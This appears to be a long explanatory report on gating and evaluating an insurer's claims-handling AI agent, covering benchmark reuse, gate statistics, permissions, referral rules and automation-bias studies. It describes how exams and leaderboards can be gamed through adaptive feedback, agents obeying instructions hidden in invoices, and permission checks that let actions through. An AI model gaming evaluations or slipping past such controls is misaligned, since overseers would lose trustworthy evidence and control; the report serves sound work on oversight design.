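The formula describes very large exams. With only 1,000 cases, a version with a true gain of exactly 4.5 points would pass in round 1 only about 70% of the time. Versions that differ on fewer cases are easier to compare, and at 5% disagreement all three gains would halve. At 20% disagreement, detecting a gain of 1 point in the first round would take about 20,000 cases, or 10,000 hours of handlers' time at half an hour per case.

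The formula also suggests how to use a large supply of cases. With 10,000 cases and ten rounds, the insurer could use a fresh exam of 1,000 cases in each round, with a 0.5% risk of error per exam. Each exam could then detect a gain of about 4.9 points. If the insurer instead put all 10,000 cases into one exam and reused it under REUSE, the exam could still detect a gain of 2.4 points in round 10 after two promotions. Fresh exams are safer if the insurer doubts it can keep the results secret, because a leak from one exam does not spoil the next.

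This drawback is partly unavoidable, because builders can exploit the exam even if they learn only whether each version was promoted. Sun and colleagues describe an attack in which builders attach a useless random change to each small but real improvement. If REUSE or a similar gate promotes the combination, the random change probably happens to suit the exam. After enough promotions, the builders combine those random changes into one version that has no real advantage over the current one but scores much better on the exam. The attack almost always succeeds eventually against a broad class of gates that compare a test result with a threshold, unless the threshold rises with the number of promotions at about the rate that REUSE uses. The proof uses graded scores instead of pass or fail, so it does not cover every gate.

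Builders learn much less from failures. Until the first promotion, the only possible history is a series of failures. The tenth version is then the one the builders would have submitted after nine failures on any exam, so the insurer has to correct only for the number of attempts. The same correction works for a fixed pass mark. This is useful because the insurer's decision differs from the one in REUSE: the insurer wants to know whether the agent is good enough to pay claims, as well as whether it is better than the last version.

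An agent with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 6% chance of passing the 500-case exam with a pass mark of 96.5%. If the builders get ten attempts and never really improve the agent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 40%, assuming independent errors. Raising the pass mark to 97.6% keeps that chance below 5%, even if the builders adapt to each failure. The stricter mark also blocks good agents more often. An agent with a true accuracy of 98% would fail about one attempt in five.

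### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public data set for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from its height, slope, soil and similar features. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to an ordinary prediction program, such as a different learning rate or set of features. The researchers did 30 runs with exams of 2,000 cases and 30 with exams of 10,000. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used a single exam throughout. They used another 50,000 cases, which no method could see, to check which promotions were real improvements.

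REUSE was compared with seven other methods. Five of them promoted whichever version had the largest gain on the exam and differed in how they chose a version to modify. The worst of these five, Elite, made 89 false promotions out of 429 (20.7%) with the smaller exam. REUSE made no false promotions in 97 with the smaller exam or in 177 with the larger.

| Method | False promotions, 2,000 cases | Final gain in accuracy | False promotions, 10,000 cases | Final gain in accuracy |
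|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each round | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of 410 | 6.85 points |
| A 5% test for each version | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

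The table does not show that counting histories produced REUSE's results. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance equally among all possible tests, also prevented every false promotion, although it ignores adaptive dependence. It made far less progress than REUSE with the smaller exam, but that may be partly because only REUSE screened versions on the development set first. In ten further runs with 2,000 cases, REUSE used the exam about four times a run. The other methods tested new versions on the exam in every round.

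Sun and colleagues also ran a variant of REUSE that opened the exam in every round. This variant also made no false promotions, but with the smaller exam it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, compared with 97 for the main version. Much of the main version's progress probably came from the screening. In another check, they weakened the screening so that more bad versions reached a 10,000-case exam. REUSE rejected all nine that were no better than the current version, while the same procedure without the exam made six false promotions in ten runs.

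Thirty clean runs are also too few to confirm a 5% error rate, since a method that failed in 9% of runs would have about a 6% chance of producing 30 clean runs in a row. False promotions did little harm to final accuracy in this experiment, where promoting the best version of each round led to almost the same accuracy as REUSE because later improvements made up for the mistakes. But an insurer that let each promoted version pay claims would bear the cost of every mistake in the meantime. The experiment covered one prediction task and no agents that act through tools, so the theorem is a better reason to trust REUSE than the zeros in the table.

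### What happens when builders see more than one score

It would help the insurer's builders to know whether a version failed on fraud, arithmetic or policy exclusions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi study how reporting such detail affects how often an exam can be reused. In their model, an exam scores each version on d criteria. The operator reports only the best score so far under whatever weighting of the criteria a user requests, much like a Ladder with many rankings.

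When an exam has several criteria, many more versions can be the best at something. Suppose one version makes errors on 10% of fraud cases and 90% of arithmetic cases, a second on 40% of each, and a third on 90% of fraud cases and 10% of arithmetic cases. On a simple average, the second sets a record and the third does not. But the third is the best on arithmetic alone, so an operator who reports records for every weighting of the criteria has to report it too. Each report gives the builders more information about the exam.

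Allouah and Duchi calculate how large the exam must be to keep these reports accurate to a fixed margin. This required size is easy to confuse with the √(k/n) error in the coin-tossing example. If the error grows as √(k/n), the exam must grow in proportion to k to keep the error constant. Adding well-chosen noise to the scores reduces the required growth to √k.

| What the builders learn | How the exam must grow with the number of versions, k |
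|---|---|
| Nothing until all versions are final | As log k |
| The exact score of every version | As k |
| A noisy score for every version | As √k |
| The best score so far on one criterion | As log k |
| The best score so far under any weighting of a fixed number of criteria | As log k, but the cost rises exponentially with the number of criteria |
| The same, when the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k | As √k |

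Going from 100 versions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. A number of criteria that grows only as fast as log k is therefore enough to lose most of the Ladder's advantage. The exam still has to grow as √k even if the operator withholds all scores and only names a version close to the best. If users may rank versions on one criterion at a time but not on mixtures, the exam has to grow that fast only when there are about as many criteria as versions.

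To see whether this matters for real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on saved results from four language-model leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The attacker works much like the coin-tossing agents. It takes two existing models and submits thousands of random rules for choosing which model answers each question. It then combines the rules that received favourable feedback into a final system that decides by majority vote. Allouah and Duchi split each benchmark's questions into three parts. They used the first only to choose the two models, gave the attacker feedback on the second, and held back the third to check the final system.

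They compared two kinds of feedback. One reported a version's overall score only when it set a new record. The other reported the version's score on every task, unless an earlier version had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. They ran 250 trials per benchmark.

With task scores, the final system ranked first on the attacked questions in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 95%. With overall records only, the range was 0.8% to 76%, with an average of 49%. All these wins were false, because the final system never ranked first on the held-back questions. Requiring a clearer improvement before reporting anything reduced the problem. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false wins to 67% with task scores and 8% with overall records,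 but larger margins can also hide real progress.

These were deliberate attacks with far more submissions than a normal project would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. The insurer can keep its separate pass marks for different groups of claims, but it is safer to tell the builders only whether the agent met them all and to give detailed feedback only on the development set.

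### What the theorems do not cover

In all these results, "true" performance means performance on the population from which the operator drew the cases, as judged by the answer key. If the exam was drawn from January's claims, REUSE guarantees nothing about claims after a flood in June. The theorems also assume that the cases are drawn independently. If 40 claims come from the same storm, an agent that misreads the storm clause may get all 40 wrong, so the exam provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

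Errors in the answer key do similar damage. Suppose the handlers who wrote the key overlooked a policy exclusion in 3% of claims. A version that learns to overlook it too will be marked right on those claims, and REUSE will correctly show that agreement with the key has improved. Adding more cases would only make the insurer more certain, mistakenly, that the version handles claims better.

The guarantee also covers only the overall score, so REUSE could promote a version that is better at arithmetic but misses more fraud. Sun and colleagues leave joint control of other measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

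Finally, the guarantees account only for feedback that the rules permit. If a handler mentions in conversation that the agent keeps failing on stolen bicycles, the builders learn something that no error budget includes. Uncounted information also leaks if the model's training data contained the exam claims, or if the builders can read the agent's logs from the test. In each of these cases, REUSE would still report a 5% error rate, because its calculation cannot detect that an assumption has failed.

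## Theory: how a sequence of gates is built and how often it errs

An exam's error guarantee, even when it holds, covers only the kinds of case the exam contains. An exam built from five hundred settled claims cannot test whether the agent would obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, or pay twice when the payment system is slow to respond. The insurer therefore adds other gates. Their number and design determine how often a bad agent passes them all and how often a good one fails.

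### What a gate record contains

For each gate, the insurer writes a short record before the test and adds the result afterwards. The record starts with what safety researchers usually call a claim, an assertion about the agent.

| Entry | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The agent pays wrongly on fewer than 1% of claims under 500 euros |
| Evidence | 300 random claims from the frozen exam, marked against the handlers' key |
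| Threshold | No wrong payments |
| Decision owner | The head of claims, who does not manage the builders |
| Result | No wrong payments in 300 claims: passed |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the model, prompt, tools or policy terms change |
| Consequence of failure | The agent stays in escalate-only mode, and the builders learn only that it failed |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a fuller record that separates the test result, the assessment of what the result supports, and the decision to deploy. Each assertion is marked as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. An assertion about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit, roughly the highest rate compatible with the result, is at or below a threshold set beforehand.

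Srivastava gives a worked example, with invented figures, of an agent that issues refunds. Testers force the agent to attempt 25 refunds larger than it is allowed to issue, and none goes through. The upper limit on the failure rate is still 13.7%, above the permitted 10%, so the assertion remains unresolved, which Srivastava's rules do not count as safe. The operator then adds a separate check on the payment server, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts. None goes through, which lowers the upper limit to 6.0%, so the assertion is supported. The agent still gets only a restricted release, to 5% of customer requests for 30 days, because nobody yet has evidence from real refunds.

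An expired authorization does not count under this scheme. Evidence can also lapse early if a component it depends on changes. In the refund example, a major model change invalidates the evidence about over-limit refunds but not the results of a drill that timed how fast the operator detects a failure. This avoids repeating every test after every update, provided someone has listed the dependencies correctly. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not yet handle a long series of small changes that together amount to a large one.

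### What each stage can see

Operators usually run the cheap and harmless tests first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends seven stages, from replaying known failures to monitoring after release. Four stages are enough to show how the sequence works for the claims agent.

| Stage | Failures it can newly reveal | What it still cannot show |
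|---|---|---|
| Offline exam | Wrong sums and missed policy exclusions | What the agent does over many steps with working tools |
| Simulation and adversarial tests | Paying twice after a timeout; obeying text hidden in an invoice | Whether real claims resemble the simulated ones |
| Shadow operation | Errors on unreadable scans, new policy terms or an unfamiliar fraud | What follows a payment, since nobody acts on the output |
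| Limited release | Faults in the real payment system; customers who change their claims once they learn what the agent pays | Failures too rare to appear in a small number of payments |

For the second stage, Qi and colleagues suggest two sandboxes (isolated environments with imitation tools). One tests whether the agent attempts unsafe actions on its own, and the other tests whether an attacker can get it past its permission checks. Qi and colleagues also recommend adding cases from shadow operation to the offline tests. Those cases belong in the development set, since the builders will tune on them.

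*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* gives some direct evidence that later stages find new failures, from 257 test runs on one commercial product. In 4 of 15 simulated conversations, the agent answered the opening question acceptably but completely lost track of the conversation when the user followed up. In 23% of the tasks that required finding information and then acting on it, the agent gave the right information but failed to act. An exam of single questions would have missed both problems. The paper also cites weak correlations, from −0.15 to 0.14, between the quality scores of its three layers, but this is weaker evidence because noisy scores would also correlate weakly.

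### How much a clean result proves

If an agent fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, its chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n. For 20 clean cases the limit is 13.9%, so an agent that fails about one time in seven could plausibly produce a clean result. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean cases, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

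As a rule of thumb, Qi and colleagues say that many teams in safety-critical fields tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. To demonstrate a rate that low on real claims, the insurer would need about 1,500 hours of handlers' time, at half an hour per case.

### False passes and false stops

The table shows how often agents with different true failure rates would pass various gates, assuming that all cases are independent.

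| Gate | Agent failing 5% of the time | Agent failing 1% | Agent failing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, no failures | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| Three such gates | 4.6% | 55% | 94% |
| 300 cases, no failures | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 74% |
| Three such gates | practically 0% | 0.01% | 41% |
| 473 cases, at most one failure | practically 0% | 5.0% | 92% |

Three small gates stop most agents that fail 5% of the time, but one 60-case gate would stop exactly as many. The three large gates block a very good agent more often than not. Together they are equivalent to a 900-case exam with no errors allowed, which rules out a failure rate of about 0.33%, although the insurer only needed to rule out 1%. A 473-case exam that allows one failure still rules out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, and the good agent passes it far more often.

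The multiplication also assumes that all the gates test for the same failure. If only the adversarial test includes invoices with hidden instructions, only that gate can catch an agent that obeys them, however many others the insurer builds. The others can still stop a good agent. An extra gate is therefore most useful when it tests for a failure that the existing gates don't cover.

Retries undo much of a gate's protection. An agent that fails 5% of the time passes a 20-case gate on 36% of attempts, so with five attempts on fresh cases it has an 89% chance of passing at least once, even if its builders change nothing between attempts. If they learn from the results and retry on the same cases, this adaptive reuse weakens the gate further. To allow five attempts and keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5%, the insurer can assign 1% to each attempt. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes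 459 clean cases per attempt instead of 299.

### When gates share cases or a grader

If three departments each run the same 20 claims, and the agent answers them the same way each time, the second and third runs give no new information. If no failures are allowed, an agent that fails 5% of the time passes all three gates 36% of the time, compared with 4.6% if each gate used an independent sample of 20 claims.

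Using the same grader at every gate similarly raises the chance of a false pass, even when the cases differ. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scoring code cannot detect the agent's main type of failure. In that event the agent passes every gate; otherwise, it passes all three 4.6% of the time. The overall chance of a false pass is then 24%, and adding more gates with the same scoring code cannot bring it below 20%.

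The three layers in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* have this weakness. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges all three and handles complex requests in the product under test. Nobody has yet compared its verdicts in the third layer with those of human judges. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which three reports agreed that a piece of work was finished. All three derived from the same failed attempt, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. Inspecting the files would have been an independent check.

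Srivastava's method assumes that safeguards fail independently only when there is evidence that they do. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, independence would make the chance of both failing 2%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Gates can also contain ordinary bugs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 47 defects in the gates of a catalogue of automated agent tasks that had already passed review and shipped. One gate, meant to ensure that images had text descriptions, accepted an image without one. Another accepted a manual that had all the required headings but nothing under them. When the gates were tried on 233 deliberately faulty items, 84 trials, including every trial for seven tasks, returned only a message that the gate could not run. The false-acceptance rate still looked perfect because the calculation left out these errors. The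 insurer can guard against this by planting known bad claims in each test and counting any check that does not run as a failure.

### Looking at live results every day

In shadow mode the insurer gets new results every day, and it may want to promote the agent as soon as the record looks good. Suppose it waits for 299 correct claims in a row. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting its first 299 claims right. But if the insurer keeps watching, it will see such a run after about 1,900 claims on average, or two days' work. An agent that fails 2% of the time would need only about three weeks on average.

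A sequential test allows the insurer to check the results repeatedly. In one simple version, the insurer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct claim multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The insurer promotes the agent when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the expected score never rises. It then follows from a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the insurer checks.

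A clean record reaches 20 after 332 claims instead of 299, a small increase, and each failure adds about 254 more. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would need about 450 claims on average. The guarantee applies to one unchanged candidate and requires correct marking and independent claims. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes the same kind of test for agents that modify themselves, where each modification must pass a gate that draws on a fixed error budget.

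### Hard gates and averaged scores

Suppose the insurer scores the agent out of 100, and it gets 95 each for accuracy, speed and record-keeping but 40 for security. The average, 81, looks respectable, but an attacker could probably talk the agent into making payments, and a hard gate on security would block the agent for that weakness.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines both approaches in a release-readiness index. The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. This gives more weight to low values, but in the insurer's example it only lowers the result from 81 to 77. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks. A defect such as a critical safety failure or a breach of tool permissions caps the total below the level needed for release, and so does missing evidence. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the index,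 reports that it separated riskier from safer agents in healthcare and finance. But the failures it predicted came from the company's own test software, and predicting them does not show that the hard blocks prevent bad releases.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) also uses gates to cap a score. It rates released versions of agents on 40 capabilities and converts the total into one of eight levels. Nine of the capabilities are gates, including limits on how long the agent can run, protection of passwords and control over actions with real consequences. An agent that is weak in one of them stays at a low level whatever its total. For levels above the third-lowest, the agent must also show the safety behaviours in actual runs, since documentation and code are not enough.

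When Naik and colleagues applied the scale to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, 17 reached the second-lowest level and one reached the level above it. They could not place the other 12 because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. The level thresholds, not the score's weights, decided the results. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. A hard gate is therefore only as reliable as the selection of its evidence. They also revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they do not intend the levels as a basis for approving deployment.

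### What is tested and what is only proposed

In the published designs, some failures should block progress outright, but the designs differ in what they examine and how long a pass lasts. Qi and colleagues' tiers cover the agent from offline tests to live use. The promote, hold or roll back rule in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* is based on the agent's answers and conversations. AgentStripes rates how well developers built an agent, and R-BED examines the whole system, including its permissions and the harm it could do. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, the evidence required depends on the authority requested.

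| Design | What blocks progress | When a pass lapses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' tiers | A repeat of a known critical failure, too many catastrophic events or successful attacks, or anomalies in live use | Known failures are replayed after every change; violations in live use trigger a rollback | Recommended in a survey |
| *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* | Any layer with a pass rate below 60%; a person decides mixed results | Tests run daily | Used on one product, without a comparison group |
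| Srivastava's R-BED | A refuted assertion, or an unresolved one with serious consequences | On a fixed date, or when a relevant component changes | One invented example |
| Naik and colleagues' AgentStripes | Weakness in a gate capability | With a new release, or after 12 months | Applied to 30 agents, but not validated |
| *Soei* | A scorecard below the standard for the level | When a measure crosses its threshold | Proposed |

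The best evidence that gates reduce false passes comes from an experiment with coding agents. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built software that lets a task move to its next stage only when fresh evidence, tied to the current source files, satisfies a gate. An agent's own statement that it has tested the code is not enough. The researchers compared different arrangements in 9,240 trials on 24 tasks, planting faults in many of the trials, and counted how often work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones went forward.

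Faulty work went forward in 31 of 1,800 trials with an ordinary loop on a limited computing budget, and in 2 of 1,800 with the gates. Huang and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance. The difference was 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5), so the gates stopped about one more piece of faulty work in every 62 trials. A third arrangement used nearly as much computing as the gated one, but its reviewer's verdict was not binding, and faulty work went forward in 14 of 1,800 trials. This suggests that much of the benefit came from enforcing the review rather than from review alone.

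The experiment used one family of models, and its 1,800 trials on 24 tasks are much less informative than trials on 1,800 different tasks would be. Huang and colleagues also report that their software never falsely declared a task finished in ten test scenarios, but by the formula for clean results, ten clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### The case against heavy gating

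A gate that blocks everything never makes a false pass, but it also withholds correct work. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 minutes to repair each of 20 real software faults. An ordinary agent repaired 14 of 20. Agents with an independent reviewer repaired 11 of 19, and agents with a full system of gates repaired 7 of 19. None of the 19 gated runs reached final approval, so the gates withheld all seven correct repairs along with the twelve failed ones.

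Fourteen of the 19 runs stopped because of problems with identifiers or report formatting. The agents had to copy long file fingerprints and task numbers into strict forms, and small mistakes blocked otherwise valid work. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving such entries to ordinary software. Their results are exploratory, because they cut the study from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing interim results. On tasks where both arrangements had a valid score, the agents with only a reviewer succeeded on four that the gated agents failed, and the reverse never happened. Chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight, but the complete lack of approvals is hard to dismiss.

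Delaying a good agent can also be expensive. Suppose 400 of the insurer's daily claims qualify for automatic payment, they average 200 euros, and each takes a handler ten minutes at 40 euros an hour. Automating them would save about 2,670 euros a day in handling costs. If every failure loses the full payment, an agent that fails 5% of the time would lose 4,000 euros a day, for a net loss of about 1,330. One that fails 0.1% of the time would lose only 80. Blocking the better agent for 20 working days would therefore forgo almost 52,000 euros in net savings, about as much as the worse agent would lose in 39 days. The break-even failure rate is 3.3%, even if handlers never make mistakes. For these payments, three gates that each require 300 perfect cases would be hard to justify.

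Gates also tend to use thresholds that are easy to set. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* requires a success rate of 80%, chosen because it was 12 to 15 points below the product's normal rate. The design target for the response-time limit was 15 seconds, but the default rose to 25 as the set of questions grew. Thresholds like these can detect a sudden decline, but they do not show whether the agent is good enough for its users.

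The usual advice is to make gates stricter as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse. The operator chooses the class at which human approval becomes mandatory. *Soei* requires no evidence from an agent that only suggests code, but it requires an agent that releases software unattended to have signed records of where its work came from, a log that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal of its authority if its performance falls.

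Under this approach, the insurer could use a fairly light gate for 200-euro payments and a much stricter one before letting the agent refuse urgent medical treatment, where the harm can't be measured in handlers' hours. It would also have to consider how often a small error could repeat. A fault that overpays by 50 euros is minor if it happens once, but not if it affects 400 claims a day for a month. During a limited release, the payment system could cap total payments at 20,000 euros a day, which would limit the loss from faults that every test had missed. Limiting the release to a few customers is weaker protection because, as Srivastava points out, it exposes fewer people without making any of them safer. Where a serious harm remains unresolved, the operator must therefore also show that a control outside the model prevents it.

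## Escalate-only operation and the steps beyond it

While the claims agent works through its gates, its account permissions prevent it from doing harm. In escalate-only mode, the account can read each claim, its attachments and the customer's policy. It can write only to a referral queue and to a note that handlers see beside the claim. It cannot make payments, change a claim's status, e-mail customers or alter its own permissions. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* starts with even narrower permissions, limiting every new agent to reading and listing, however well it did in tests.

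Even these two write permissions can do some harm. If handlers never reach the end of the queue, a claim that the agent ranks last every day never gets a decision. The insurer can prevent this with a maximum waiting time that overrides the ranking. The note can also mislead a handler, especially if the agent copies text into it from a fraudulent invoice.

### Why the limit belongs in the permissions

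If the agent's account has no permission to pay, any payment it attempts will fail. Giving the agent full access and telling it in the prompt never to pay is less reliable. A language model processes the insurer's prompt and the invoice as one stretch of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in the invoice instead of the insurer's. It may also pay by mistake.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes this argument for agents in general. An agent controlled by an attacker still has only the authority its operator delegated to it, and every relevant control must approve an action before it goes ahead. The paper argues for these properties from the design's structure but does not formally prove them. AWS similarly puts its binding checks outside the agent's process and treats the faster checks inside it as a first filter.

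Permissions can fail too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue meant to hold certain actions for human approval. An audit found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. The insurer can look for the same fault by switching off its permission service in a test environment and checking that an attempt to pay a claim from the agent's account fails.

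### What happens while a referral waits

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives a formal account of referral. Let s be the current state of the records, a the action in question and P the set of requests waiting for an answer. A referral changes

(s, P) into (s, P ∪ {(s, a)}).

The request joins the waiting list and the records stay as they were. By the time a person answers, other events may have changed the records to a new state, sₜ. If the person allows the action, the system applies it to sₜ. If the person refuses, sₜ stays unchanged. Either way, the request leaves the list.

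An approved action applies to the current records, so the system cannot rely on the check it made before the referral. Suppose the agent, in approval mode, prepares a 300-euro payment for a burst pipe on Monday. On Tuesday the customer telephones and a handler pays the claim. On Wednesday another handler approves Monday's request. Unless the system checks the claim again, the customer receives the money twice.

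A second check just before payment leaves less time for another process to change the claim, but a change could still occur between the check and the payment. Fernandez proves that the check and the action must form one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction. The proof assumes that other processes can change the records at the worst possible moment. The problem does not arise if nothing else can change the claim. In escalate-only mode the handler makes the payment, so the handler's claims system has to make this check.

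Shajari adds a version number for the agent's authority, which goes up whenever that authority changes. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the version is 42 when the order reaches execution, the order fails. Demoting an agent therefore also stops the actions it has already queued.

In Fernandez's definitions, a request stays on the list until someone allows or refuses it. Silence never counts as consent, but a request could wait forever. The insurer therefore needs a deadline, after which an unanswered referral goes to a second person. If that person does not answer either, the claim should return to the ordinary queue, marked as not investigated.

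### The arithmetic of flags and misses

Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 claims need a specialist's investigation. The agent flags 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980.

| | Needs investigation | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. If an investigator spends 12 minutes on each flag at 40 euros an hour, each wrong flag costs 8 euros and slightly delays an honest customer. A missed claim goes to the handler who would have decided it anyway. Radiology software that moves urgent scans up a reading list relies on the same asymmetry.

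The asymmetry disappears if handlers check unflagged claims less carefully. Suppose that before the agent was introduced, handlers spotted 10 of the 20 claims that needed investigation each day. If the agent correctly flags 18 and handlers check the rest as carefully as before, staff would find 19, assuming that investigators recognise every correct flag. If handlers stopped looking for problems in unflagged claims, staff would find 18.

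Now suppose fraudsters change their methods and the agent flags only 8 of the 20. Careful handlers would find 6 of the other 12, for a total of 14. Handlers who assumed unflagged claims were safe would find none of them, leaving a total of 8, which is fewer than the insurer caught before it had an agent.

The insurer would not see this happening, because a missed claim looks like any other paid claim. To find misses, it has to audit unflagged claims at random. With 2 misses among 933 claims, it would need about 467 audits to find one on average, and there would still be a 25% chance of finding none. At 12 minutes each, those audits would take more than 90 hours.

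A steady sample is more practical. Auditing 50 unflagged claims a day would find a miss about every nine working days, and each miss found would represent about 19 in total. At that rate, measuring the agent's 90% detection rate precisely would take many months. A fall to 40% would show much sooner, because the same audits would find about two misses every three days. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases, and comparing people's verdicts with the monitor's for each risk level and monitor version separately.

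### Chow's rule: when to act and when to refer

Once the agent has permission to pay, it must choose between paying and referring each claim. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, gives the choice with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong about a claim, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Acting costs pL on average, and referring costs c. The agent should therefore act only if

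pL < c, or p < c/L.

If a review costs 8 euros and an error costs 400, referring a case is cheaper than paying it once the probability of error exceeds 8/400, or 2%. Errors from paying without review cost an average of 4 euros per case at a probability of 1% and 20 euros at 5%.

This version assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they get a share q of referred claims wrong, referring costs c + qL and the limit rises to c/L + q. With a reviewer error rate of 1%, the agent should act on its own when its chance of error is below 3%.

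The rule applies only after promotion, because until then the agent may not act, however low the error probability. If the agent could act whenever its own estimate of p was low enough, it would in effect set its own authority. Suppose it estimates a 1% risk for a group of claims on which it is actually wrong 5% of the time. It would pay them all, and each would cost the insurer 12 euros more on average than a referral. The insurer must first check that the agent is wrong on about 1% of the claims for which it estimates a 1% risk, and it can collect the data for this check while the agent has no authority to pay.

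Even then, the rule minimises only the average loss, so it is a poor guide to the irreparable harms and repeated faults that require stricter gates.

In escalate-only mode, the agent needs a different threshold, one for deciding when to flag a claim. Investigating a bad claim saves 400 euros if nobody else would have caught it, but only 200 on average if handlers would have caught half of such claims anyway. In the second case, an 8-euro investigation is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than a 4% chance of being bad. On cost alone, the insurer could tolerate many more false flags than it gets now, as long as the people who receive them stay attentive.

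### What controlled studies show about reviewers

Designers usually assume that a person judges a referred case as well as they would have if the AI had never been involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease.

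The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two groups. One group saw all of a model's predictions. The other saw only some of them and, in place of the rest, a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld some correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, because no real filter would be perfect.

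The table gives the results for the conditions on which the filter would withhold a prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra needless treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong advice. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, or that the predictions they did see may have distracted them from the other conditions.

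The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Tiredness could explain part of the rise, since everyone did the unaided cases first. The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. The study used written cases in an online survey, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller. The result gives the insurer a reason to have the agent's note list what it checked and what it left unresolved, because a handler could take a bare referral to mean that the agent found no fraud.

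#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Several recent experiments measured how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and from incorrect to correct in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public on an identification task. People switched to incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

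*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, reports much lower figures. Accepting a wrong prediction did harm in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its wrong predictions did harm. The total was low more because the model was accurate than because readers caught its mistakes.

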